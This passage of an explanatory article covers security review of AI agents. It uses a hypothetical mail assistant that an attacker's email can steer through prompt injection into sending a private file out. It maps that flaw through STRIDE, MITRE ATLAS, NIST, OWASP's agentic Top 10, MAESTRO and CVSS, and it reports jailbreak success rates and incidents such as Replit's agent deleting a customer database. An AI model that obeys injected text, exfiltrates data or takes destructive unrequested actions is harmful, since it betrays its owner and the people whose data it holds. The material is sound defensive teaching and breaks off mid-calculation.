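# Security assessment of AI agent software: risk frameworks, severity scores and their validity

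## What is an AI agent's software, and what does a security score claim about it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools that let it, for example, search files, run commands or send messages. Security reviewers try to find out how an attacker could turn those actions against the agent's owner, and how much the owner should worry. They usually produce a table of problems, each rated with a label such as High or a number between 0 and 10, and developers often use these ratings to decide what to fix first. Reviewers worked this way on ordinary software long before language models, and most of their vocabulary carried over to agents.

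### One request through a mail assistant

A hypothetical mail assistant reads its user's inbox and shared files, remembers past sessions and sends mail without asking for approval. The user types, "Go through the new mail and answer whatever you can."

The request goes first to the agent code, the ordinary software between the model and its tools. Some papers, such as *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), call this code the runtime. One part of it, the prompt builder, combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, notes from earlier sessions (the agent's memory) and descriptions of the available tools into one long text. The model takes in that text and returns more text, here a request to list unread messages. A parser turns the reply into a structured command, a permission gate checks whether the agent may carry it out, and a dispatcher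 passes it to the right tool.

The mail tool is part of a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface. The protocol distinguishes the host (the application the user sees), the client (a connector inside the host) and the server, which can supply data and prompt templates as well as tools. The server fetches forty messages from the mailbox. The prompt builder adds them to the text and calls the model again, and the loop continues until the model's output includes no further action.

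The assistant may also have skills, which are installable packages that give an agent new abilities, such as handling expense claims. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder with one file of instructions, though the folder can also hold scripts. Anthropic created the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. When an invoice arrives, the agent code loads the skill and adds its text to the rest of the prompt.

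The mail assistant also has permission to read the whole mailbox and the shared drive, and to write to any address. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, ties the level of risk directly to such privileges. One of its examples of an overly broad grant is an email assistant with write access to any inbox. Zhang and colleagues add that when an agent runs on the user's own machine, every stage of its code has the same privileges, so no internal boundary contains a fault in one stage.

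Untrusted text enters when the mail assistant retrieves the forty messages, because anyone who knows the user's address can write one. The prompt builder then combines a stranger's words with the developer's instructions in a single text. The privileged action comes at the end, with the command to send. The assistant's flaw is that text in an incoming message can make it send a file to an outsider. This is a case of prompt injection, in which the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction.

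*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The mail assistant has all three by design, and so do real products. The paper cites a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which hidden prompts could extract sensitive data.

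The mail assistant's agent code lacks a check between reading a stranger's text and sending a file out. This fault is hard to assign to any one component, since the parser parses correctly and the mail server sends what an authorised agent tells it to send. Better logins would not help, and neither would the tighter authorization rules that the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced in July, because the request to send comes from a properly authorised agent. Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent can be unsafe even when each component is correct, because safety depends on whether the code between the components preserves the guarantees that each of them assumes.

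### From weakness to risk

Reviewers use several terms for what is wrong with the mail assistant, and readers who treat these terms as synonyms can easily misread a score.

A *weakness* is a type of mistake, considered apart from any product. For example, "the program lets outside text steer a sensitive operation" describes a weakness. The usual catalogue of weaknesses is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), whose *News & Events* (2026) lists 28 October as the release date for version 5.0. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a *vulnerability* as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a particular product that someone can exploit, causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The mail assistant's flaw is a vulnerability if a message can actually cause a file to leak.

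A *finding* is one suspected or confirmed problem recorded in a review. A reviewer might reasonably record one after seeing that the prompt builder copies message bodies into the prompt and that the send tool accepts attachments. If the send tool blocks attachments to addresses outside the company, the weakness remains, but an attacker can't use this route. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, list the ways a suspicion can fail: the attacker's input may never reach the weak spot, the attack may need a state that the agent isn't in, or a defence may block it. From the code of five popular open-source agents, they derived an average of 14 candidate attack paths per agent, then tried them on the running agents. About 63 percent worked. A review of the code alone would have listed all seventy or so without separating the paths that worked from those that didn't.

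*Severity* is how bad the consequences are if someone exploits the flaw. In the mail assistant's case, an outsider obtains a private file. Scoring systems often also count how easy the flaw is to exploit, and this attack takes one email. *Likelihood* is the probability that someone successfully exploits the flaw in a stated setting and period, such as at this company within a year. *Risk* combines likelihood and consequence for one deployment. *STRIDE-AI (2026)*, a review method for AI systems, rates each from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. However, it gives its top likelihood grade to attacks that need little expertise and have automated tools. That grade measures ease, and even an easy attack may never happen if nobody is interested in the inbox.

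Two people might use the same version of the mail assistant, with identical code. One is a developer who runs it on a test account with invented messages, a shared folder of dummy files and an address that nobody outside the team knows. The attack works every time, but an attacker would get only a dummy file. The other is a partner in a law firm who uses it while handling a takeover. The partner's address is on the firm's website and the shared folder holds the client's highest bid, so one message from a stranger could lose the client the deal.

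A severity score that a reviewer computes from the software alone will also be the same in both places. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code (2026)*, which scored a list of findings with CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the most familiar scoring method), warns that such scores don't account for the defences around a system or whether anyone is currently exploiting the flaw. This is true of the basic CVSS score, but CVSS has optional parts that cover both. So a reviewer who rates the mail assistant's flaw "High" is claiming that the flaw exists, that exploiting it would do serious damage, and usually that exploiting it is fairly easy. The rating doesn't cover whether anyone will try, or whether this inbox holds anything worth stealing.

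Some severity ratings describe only how bad similar mistakes have been in other products. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code (2025)* ran a scanner over code in public repositories and took its severity ratings from the CVSS scores of published vulnerabilities with the same weakness type. Such ratings are useful for a survey of thousands of files, but they are a poor guide to a single agent, where the harm depends on what the agent can access.

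### Four kinds of "standard"

Reviewers often say they follow recognised standards and name several. The documents they name fall into four kinds, and only one kind is used to produce a score. The most common publishers are OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government.

| Kind of document | Examples | Question for the reviewer | On the mail assistant |
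|---|---|---|---|
| List of common risks | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | What tends to go wrong in systems like this? | Outside text redirects the agent's goal |
| Catalogue of attack techniques | MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK | How do attackers go about it? | Plant instructions in a message, then get data out through a tool |
| Method for finding threats | STRIDE | What could go wrong in this particular design? | Follow each message from the inbox to the send command |
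| Scoring system | CVSS; AIVSS, OWASP's system for agents | How bad is this flaw? | A number from 0 to 10 |

STRIDE gives reviewers a method for finding threats as well as a list of them. Its letters stand for six types of threat, from spoofing to elevation of privilege. Zhang and colleagues applied it to OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. They drew a diagram of how data moves through the program and marked where it crosses from something the program does not control into something privileged. At each crossing they asked what attacker-controlled data comes through, what privileged operation follows, and which component stands in between. In the mail assistant, the attacker controls the message bodies, the privileged operation is sending a file, and the prompt builder and permission gate stand in between. A reviewer who had never heard of prompt injection could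 find the flaw by asking these questions.

Some papers use lists of common risks for other purposes. *The Agent Incident Registry (2026)*, a catalogue of AI agent failures, tags 451 records with codes from OWASP's agentic list, but states that the codes index mechanisms and are neither severity scores nor estimates of real-world risk. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* mapped its findings to OWASP's general Top 10 to evaluate their real-world impact, which it did to make up for what CVSS leaves out. A list of common risks can't measure the impact of a particular flaw. A flaw's place on the list shows that flaws of its type matter across many applications, and the law firm and the test account would get the same entry.

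The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, also appears in these reviews but fits none of the four rows. It guides organisations in managing AI risk generally, and Errico and colleagues observe that it does not specifically address agents that call tools dynamically.

### CVE records

Reviewers use a CVE identifier to make clear which flaw in which product they mean. The identifiers come from the CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The Copilot flaw, for example, is CVE-2025-32711. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, and SecurityWeek's *CISA: CVE Program to Focus on Vulnerability Data Quality* put their number at more than 460 as of 2025. Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products, and others are research groups, bug bounty companies or national response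 teams. The authority closest to the product, often its maker, has the first right to assign an identifier. If a vulnerability is already public and that authority declines or does not respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the program decides whether the vulnerability exists and has another authority number it.

The program's rules require a record to identify an affected product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw in prose and point to at least one public reference. The rules do not require a severity score.

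The CVE rules bar authorities from refusing an identifier solely because the technology is AI. They also direct authorities not to assign identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. If a bank builds the mail assistant for its own staff, the flaw will get no CVE record, however serious it is, though it might get one if a company sells the same code. Whether sending mail without approval counts as a vulnerability is also open to argument. The rules count surprising and insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but they let an authority pass over defaults that are well documented and widely known, and the manual could clearly document this one.

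The absence of CVE records therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe. Lv and colleagues confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by running the agents, and 12 of the issues they reported had identifiers when they wrote. The catalogue is also growing fast. In *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, O'Flaherty (2026) counted more than 67,000 new records by mid-September and attributed the growth to AI-assisted research. In *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, Abdullahi (2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Nobody can treat them all as urgent, which is one reason people rely so heavily on the scores.

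### The course of a review

*STRIDE-AI* lays out six phases: defining the scope, listing the assets, modelling the threats, looking for vulnerabilities, attacking the system, and reporting with a ranked list of repairs. Many reviews follow roughly this order, though some don't involve running the agent.

For the mail assistant, the reviewer must first establish which model the assistant will use and whether the review covers the mail server, which another company may have written. The review also depends on what the reviewer can access. Lv and colleagues assume a reviewer inside the organisation who has the source code, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings. The threat model then describes who might attack and with what means. Here the attacker is a stranger who can send mail but cannot talk to the agent directly or change its settings. This matches what Errico and colleagues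 call a content injection adversary.

Static analysis means examining code and configuration without running them, either by reading them or by using a scanner that looks for known patterns and traces how data moves. Errico and colleagues point out that it relies on the assumption that the code determines the program's behaviour in advance, whereas an agent's next tool call depends on the model and the input the model has just received.

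Runtime testing means running the agent, usually in an isolated copy of its environment, and observing what it does under attack. For the mail assistant, a tester would send messages containing planted instructions to a copy of the inbox and count how often the assistant sends a file out.

In the findings table, a typical row for the mail assistant would list the prompt builder and the send tool, describe the path between them, and give a severity of High and a likelihood of 4 out of 5. If the product has not yet shipped, there is no record of attacks on it, so the 4 is the reviewer's own estimate. The last column contains the recommendation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. For the mail assistant, that could mean blocking its access to shared files while it processes mail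 from strangers, or asking the user before it sends any attachment to a new address.

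## What do the main security frameworks tell a reviewer to look for?

Most reviewers start a findings table from one or more published frameworks. For agents, the usual choices are STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications and MAESTRO. STRIDE begins with a diagram of the program, ATLAS with the behaviour of attackers, and the NIST framework with the organisation that runs the system. A reviewer who applies all five to the mail assistant will find the same flaw under several names, with different advice each time.

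### STRIDE

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE at Microsoft in 1999 for ordinary software. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data), repudiation (denying an action that nobody can prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (doing something without permission). Each threat violates a property the program should have, as elevation of privilege violates authorisation.

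The reviewer goes through the six letters at each trust boundary, like those Zhang and colleagues marked on their diagram of OpenClaw. One boundary in the mail assistant is the point where the forty messages enter the prompt. Spoofing here could be a message forged to look as if it came from the user's manager. Tampering could be text that gets into the assistant's memory and changes later sessions. For repudiation, the reviewer checks whether the logs would show if a file was sent because of the user's request or because of instructions in a message. Denial of service could be a message that keeps the assistant calling tools until the month's budget runs out.

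The flaw fits two STRIDE categories. It is elevation of privilege because a stranger who can only send mail gets to use the user's permission to send files, and information disclosure because a private file leaves the company. STRIDE has no rule for choosing between them, but the choice hardly matters. *STRIDE-AI* cites Adam Shostack's 2014 textbook for the method, and Shostack treats the categories as a way to find threats rather than classify them.

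Where the reviewer draws the boundaries matters much more. Suppose the reviewer puts the model and the agent code inside one trusted box because the same company runs both. The command to send a file then crosses no boundary until it reaches the mail server, so the reviewer has no reason to question it. A reviewer who draws the model outside the box will treat everything it produces as untrusted input, and will probably notice that the permission gate doesn't check where a file is going. Two competent people can draw different diagrams of the same program, and STRIDE has no rule for deciding which is right. It also includes no tests and no way to rank threats.

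### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations published the first version of ATLAS in 2020, under another name. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. A *tactic* is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting in, staying in or getting data out, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Case studies show how attackers or researchers have combined techniques.

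The early catalogue mostly covered attacks on models, such as poisoning training data or copying a model by querying it many times. In 2025 MITRE worked with Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, to add fourteen techniques and sub-techniques for attacking agents. They include planting content in an agent's memory, altering its configuration and extracting data through its tool calls.

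With ATLAS, the reviewer would describe the mail assistant's flaw as a chain of steps. The attacker plants instructions in a message, which ATLAS calls indirect prompt injection. The assistant then fetches a file from the shared drive and sends it out with the send tool. If the message also gets a note into the assistant's memory, the chain includes a persistence step, and deleting the message will no longer end the attack. A tester can turn these steps almost directly into a test plan. ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations. Two that closely fit this case are having a person approve the agent's actions and restricting tool calls while the agent is handling untrusted data.

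ATLAS doesn't rank its techniques by how often attackers use them or how much damage they do, so a reviewer who matches an agent to twelve techniques still doesn't know which to try first. *STRIDE-AI* also criticizes the catalogue for lacking an assessment workflow. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, say that ATLAS and OWASP's list for language model applications each give only a partial view of AI threats. The gap is real, though both papers are promoting their own methods to fill it.

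### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary framework on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The framework covers every kind of AI risk, including unfairness and environmental harm, so security is only a small part of it.

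NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. An organization sets policies and makes named people responsible (*Govern*). It establishes what the system is for, what it consists of and whom it could harm (*Map*). It assesses the risks identified under Map (*Measure*) and decides what to do about them (*Manage*). Each function is divided into numbered outcomes, which NIST says "do not constitute a checklist".

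The law firm from the earlier example could use the framework like this. Under Govern, it decides who is responsible for the mail assistant and what happens if the company behind the mail server has a breach. Under Map, it records that the assistant reads mail from strangers and holds documents about a takeover, then estimates how likely and how serious a leak would be (outcome Map 5.1). NIST suggests basing the estimate on expected use, past uses of similar systems and public incident reports, among other data. Under Measure, the firm evaluates and documents the assistant's security (Measure 2.7) in conditions similar to those it will run in (Measure 2.3). Under Manage, it might decide that the assistant may draft replies but not send attachments.

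A reviewer who hadn't already heard of prompt injection wouldn't learn to look for it from these outcomes. The framework calls for testing before deployment and regularly afterwards, and for regular assessments that involve people other than the system's front-line developers. It doesn't specify which attacks to try or what counts as a pass.

NIST's framework has no scoring formula either. *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk in the familiar way, as likelihood and consequence together, but gives no scales for the two and no rule for combining them. Muhammad and colleagues regard this as a failing because it leaves organisations aware of risks they can't rank. NIST may have held back because, as it notes, experts don't agree on robust ways to measure AI risk, metrics can be oversimplified or gamed, and being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low. One outcome under Measure is a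 written record of the risks that an organisation will not or cannot measure, which few findings tables include.

NIST also does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation is willing to bear. The law firm might find a one percent chance of leaking the bid intolerable, while the developer with the test account accepts that dummy files will certainly leak. Both would be using the framework properly. A reviewer who writes that an agent "fails NIST" has therefore applied their own risk tolerance without stating it.

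NIST is revising the framework, mainly for reasons other than agents. According to a notice added later to the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year to develop, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, and its review board included members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduce the ten entries and link some of them to incidents.

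| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident cited |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Outside text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool to do harm | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A component that the agent loads while running, such as an MCP server, is malicious | GitHub MCP exploit |
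| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Ordinary language ends up running as code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Planted content alters behaviour long after the first contact | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Forged messages between agents misdirect a whole group | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A false signal spreads through automated systems and grows | None |
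| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent conceals things or acts on its own account | Replit |

A reviewer checks whether each entry on the list could apply to the agent and consults OWASP's mitigations for those that could. The mail assistant's flaw belongs under ASI01. The incident listed with that entry is EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability, which closely resembles the mail assistant's case. But the flaw also fits ASI02, because the assistant misuses a legitimate send tool, and arguably ASI03, because the assistant's permissions are far too broad. If the planted text reaches the assistant's memory, ASI06 applies as well.

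TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reported that the list came from real incidents and not theory, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues call the risks "not theoretical". Only two of the six incidents they name happened in the field: somebody inserted destructive instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, and Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database without any attacker. In the other four (EchoLeak, the GitHub exploit, AutoGPT and the Gemini attack), security researchers showed that an attack worked. The six cases are good evidence that such failures are possible, but little evidence of how common each one is. The two announcements describe expert input and review but give no formula for ordering the entries, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that ASI01 is worse than ASI06 for a particular agent.

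Readers can easily confuse the agentic Top 10 with the ten "core risks" in AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agents. The two lists overlap heavily, and both include tool misuse, memory manipulation, supply chains and cascading failures. AIVSS also lists the unsafe control of critical systems and *agent untraceability*, the difficulty of establishing afterwards which agent did what and on whose behalf. Neither has its own entry in the Top 10. AIVSS has no direct counterpart to the Top 10 entries on code execution, human trust and rogue agents. Manipulation of the agent's goals comes first in the Top 10 and last in AIVSS, so a finding labelled "OWASP agentic risk no. 1" could mean either goal hijacking or tool misuse, the first AIVSS risk. OWASP also publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers language model applications in general and had a new edition in September 2026. Reviewers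 can avoid most of the confusion by giving the full code and edition.

### MAESTRO

Ken Huang published the MAESTRO framework (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome) in February 2025 through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Huang argued that older methods such as STRIDE leave out problems caused by autonomy, learning and interactions between agents, and proposed dividing an agent system into seven layers.

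The lowest layer is the foundation model. The next four are data operations (for the mail assistant, the inbox, the shared drive and the memory), agent frameworks (roughly the agent code), deployment and infrastructure, and evaluation and observability, which includes logs and monitoring. The sixth layer, security and compliance, applies to all the others. The seventh is the agent ecosystem, where agents interact with users, tools and other agents. The reviewer assigns the parts of the system to these layers, goes through the threats that Huang lists for each, and looks for threats that cross layers. The reviewer then rates each threat by likelihood and impact and plans mitigations.

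Searching across layers is the step most likely to catch the mail assistant's flaw. The message arrives through the data layer, where receiving mail from strangers is normal. The agent code then fails to separate it from instructions, and the harm appears in the top layer, where Huang lists both goal manipulation and tool misuse. A reviewer who checked each layer separately might pass all of them, much as Zhang and colleagues found agents unsafe even when every component was correct.

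Reviewers using MAESTRO assign the ratings themselves and often have to decide which layer a component belongs to. The mail server, for example, could count as a data source, part of the agent framework or a member of the ecosystem, and the threats to consider depend on that choice. Much of the top layer is irrelevant to a single assistant with one user, because it covers agents that trade, compete or impersonate one another.

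### The same flaw in all five

| Framework | Where the mail assistant's flaw lands | Test | Control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Elevation of privilege, leading to information disclosure | None | Only a property to restore, authorisation | None |
| MITRE ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, then data theft through a tool call | Steps to imitate, but no procedure | Linked mitigations | None |
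| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No category of attack; Map 5.1 and Measure 2.7 apply | Calls for testing but doesn't specify it | None specific to the flaw | None |
| OWASP agentic Top 10 | ASI01, overlapping with ASI02 and ASI03 | None prescribed | Mitigations for each entry | None |
| MAESTRO | A threat across the data, framework and ecosystem layers | None prescribed | Mitigations by layer | The reviewer's own likelihood and impact |

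None of the five frameworks produces a severity score unless the reviewer supplies the numbers. When a findings table cites one of them next to a rating of High, the framework supports the description of the flaw but is not the source of the rating.

The number of findings also depends on the framework. A careful reviewer using OWASP's list could record this flaw three times, under goal hijacking, tool misuse and privilege abuse, while the same reviewer using ATLAS might well record it once, as an attack chain. An agent with thirty findings in one review is therefore not necessarily less secure than an agent with ten in another.

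Some frameworks also miss accidents. Suppose the assistant confuses two contacts who share a first name and emails the client's bid to the wrong one. ATLAS doesn't cover this because there is no adversary. STRIDE would cover it only if the reviewer thought to consider disclosure without an attacker. OWASP's tenth entry, on rogue agents, is closer, but a simple mix-up hardly fits it. The NIST framework easily covers the mistake because it includes harm from any cause. STRIDE, however, would lead a reviewer to consider whether the assistant's budget could be exhausted, which none of OWASP's ten agentic entries specifically addresses.

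The frameworks are less independent than they appear, because some of the same people worked on several of them. Apostol Vassilev of NIST sat on the review board for OWASP's list and is the first-named author of NIST's latest catalogue of attacks on AI. Michael Bargury of Zenity, who co-leads AIVSS, also sat on that board, and Zenity helped MITRE extend ATLAS. Huang, who wrote MAESTRO, contributed to the OWASP list. When several frameworks point to the same danger, their agreement is therefore closer to one shared expert opinion than to several separate ones. Shared contributors are normal in a young field with few specialists, and these people may well be right.

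### An attempt to combine them

*STRIDE-AI*, which appeared in May 2026, tries to combine the NIST framework for governance, ATLAS and an adapted STRIDE for finding threats, OWASP's language model list for checks, and a final score. It redefines each STRIDE category for AI. Tampering becomes data or model poisoning, and repudiation becomes the loss of records that would trace an output to its source. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker recovers training data by querying the model. Elevation of privilege becomes "alignment bypass", which means getting the model to ignore its safety training.

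These meanings suit a chatbot better than an agent. In the original STRIDE, a private file leaving the mail assistant is a clear case of information disclosure. In the adapted version, the letter I is about training data, which never included the file. A reviewer who used only the adapted table would find the injection under alignment bypass but could overlook the theft of the file.

The score multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A product of 20 or more is Critical, 12 to 19 is High, 6 to 11 is Medium, and anything lower is Low. An impact of 5 covers catastrophes such as leaking personal data or bypassing all safety measures.

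The paper tests the method once, on a chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small open model. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products, and its prompt included customer emails. The testers wrote 50 attack prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each one three times, for a total of 150 attempts. Two reviewers judged the responses and settled disagreements by discussion. The flaw scored 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which multiply to 20, a Critical rating. The testers then stripped markup from incoming documents and labeled retrieved emails as emails in the prompt.

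| Type of attack | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions split across fragments of a message | 90 | 20 |
| Escalating role-play | 85 | 20 |
| Manipulation of the context | 80 | 15 |
| Injection through retrieved documents | 75 | 10 |
| Direct jailbreak | 70 | 10 |
| All attempts together | 80 | 15 |

The improvement is large, but the figures are rough. Thirty attempts per category can't give 85 or 15 percent, so the percentages are presumably rounded to the nearest five. An attempt also counted as a success if the chatbot only went off topic, which is much less harmful than leaking data. In the paper's main example, the chatbot appears to grant administrator rights and print a table of users, but the paper doesn't describe any tool that would have let it do either, so the model may have made up the reply. With an agent, a tester can settle this by checking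 whether it actually sent the file.

After the repairs, the paper lowered likelihood to 2 and kept impact at 5, for a score of 10 (Medium). It doesn't explain how a 15 percent success rate becomes a 2, since its scale defines likelihood only by the expertise and tools an attacker needs. The Medium label may also be too reassuring. If one planted message in ten still worked on the mail assistant, and each message were an independent try, a stranger who sent ten would have about a 65 percent chance of getting a file.

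The paper acknowledges that its scoring "relies heavily on analyst judgment" and that different assessors could reach different scores. It leaves a study with several assessors to future work. It also acknowledges that a single test on one small model is weak evidence for a general method.

### Which newer standards require testing?

NIST is working on several documents that apply to agents, but none yet requires anyone to test an agent by attacking it. The most recent, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), is a draft released on 9 November and open for comment until 18 December. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage in a system's life at which they happen. NIST (2026) describes it as focused on attacks on agentic systems, with a new index for them. The draft should help reviewers name attacks consistently,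 but it doesn't provide a test or a score. NIST has also begun a series on verifying agents' identities and permissions, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), but better identity checks would not fix the mail assistant's flaw.

NIST's control overlays are likely to matter more to reviewers. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes one overlay for single agents and one for groups of agents. (The project changed its name because an executive order of September 2026 told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) In January, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) listed the agent volume last of five and set targets of mid-year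 for the first drafts and 2027 for the full series. On 20 October the newest document on the project's page was still that January outline, which concerns predictive AI. Reviewers therefore had no NIST agent controls to follow yet. SP 800-53 contains a control for penetration testing, so the agent overlay could eventually require it.

OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes how to stop an agent's actions while it runs. Zenity's chief technology officer co-created it and released it as open source, according to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*. OWASP presented it as part of its own project in September 2026. (Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials.) The standard requires the agent's code to pause at set points, such as just before a tool call, and consult a second program called the guardian,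 which can allow the action, deny it, change it, ask a person or defer the decision.

The Agent Control Standard would suit the mail assistant well. The missing check belongs at the pause before the send command, where a guardian could ask the user whenever a file is about to go to a new address. An optional part of the standard labels data with its origin, which would allow a stricter rule against attaching files when the request came from an incoming message. But the draft conformance rules for version 0.1.0 cover only the connection between agent and guardian, the points at which the agent must pause, the possible answers and the audit record. They don't include an attack test or set a minimum policy, so a mail assistant whose guardian approved every send could apparently meet them.

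AIUC-1, a standard for certifying AI agents, is the exception. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that insures agents, launched it in 2025. It covers security, privacy, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. The 2025 version requires adversarial testing by a third party at least every three months, as well as outside tests of the agent's tool calls. To certify the mail assistant, someone other than its maker would have to run it and attack it every quarter. The certificate would still depend on which attacks the testers tried and how closely their copy of the assistant matched the law firm's, including its permissions and shared drive.

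## How do general scoring methods turn a reviewer's judgement into a number?

Reviewers usually score a flaw with one of two general methods. With CVSS, the reviewer picks a category for each of eight properties of the flaw, and an equation converts the choices into a score from 0 to 10. With the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology, the reviewer rates sixteen factors from 0 to 9, averages them into a likelihood and an impact, and looks up the result in a table. The designers of both methods had ordinary software in mind. Either method can give the mail assistant's flaw several different ratings, even when the arithmetic is correct.

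### The CVSS metrics

FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports computer security incident response teams, maintains CVSS, which first appeared in 2004. Version 4.0 has been current since November 2023, but version 3.1 is easier to follow because a reader can work its equation by hand.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* divides the metrics into three groups. The Base group describes the flaw itself. The other two groups are optional. One adjusts the score as circumstances change, such as when a patch is released, and the other adjusts it for a particular organisation's setup. Most published scores use only the Base group.

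| Base metric | What the reviewer judges | Categories and their constants |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How remote the attacker can be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
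| User Interaction (UI) | Whether someone other than the attacker must take part | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the harm reaches resources under a different security authority | Unchanged or Changed, which selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much secrecy is lost | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How far data stops being trustworthy | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
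| Availability (A) | How much of the service is lost | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The reviewer writes the eight choices as a vector, a string that pairs each metric's abbreviation with the first letter of the chosen category. For example, AV:N means that the Attack Vector is Network. One reasonable vector for the mail assistant describes a Network attack of Low complexity that needs no privileges or user interaction and leaves Scope Unchanged. The attack causes a High loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector with it. There are 2,592 possible Base vectors but only 101 possible scores, so a 7.5 without its vector could represent many different sets of judgements.

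Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

Some of the choices for the mail assistant are fairly easy. The attacker needs no account, so Privileges Required is None. Only one file leaks, but Confidentiality is still High, because FIRST allows that rating when the attacker gets "only some restricted information" whose disclosure does direct, serious harm. The client's bid clearly qualifies. A reviewer would also choose High for the test account's dummy files, because a Base score assumes a reasonable worst case.

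Network is the better choice for the Attack Vector, although Local also seems to fit. FIRST tells reviewers to choose Network when the attack needs a network connection to succeed, even if only to carry the stolen data out, and the mail assistant has to email the file to the attacker. According to FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), a flaw is Local if one component receives malicious data over a network and passes it to a separate, vulnerable component, as when a browser downloads a document and opens it in a faulty office program. The mail server passes messages to the agent code in much the same way. Choosing Local would lower the score from 7.5 to 6.2.

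### Working out the score

The equation has two parts, one for impact and one for ease of attack. With the vector above:

- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) = 1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1 = 0.56
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
- Score = 3.595 + 3.887 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5 (High)

CVSS always rounds up to the next tenth and caps the score at 10. If Scope is Changed, the formula for impact is different and the total gets a bonus of 8 percent:

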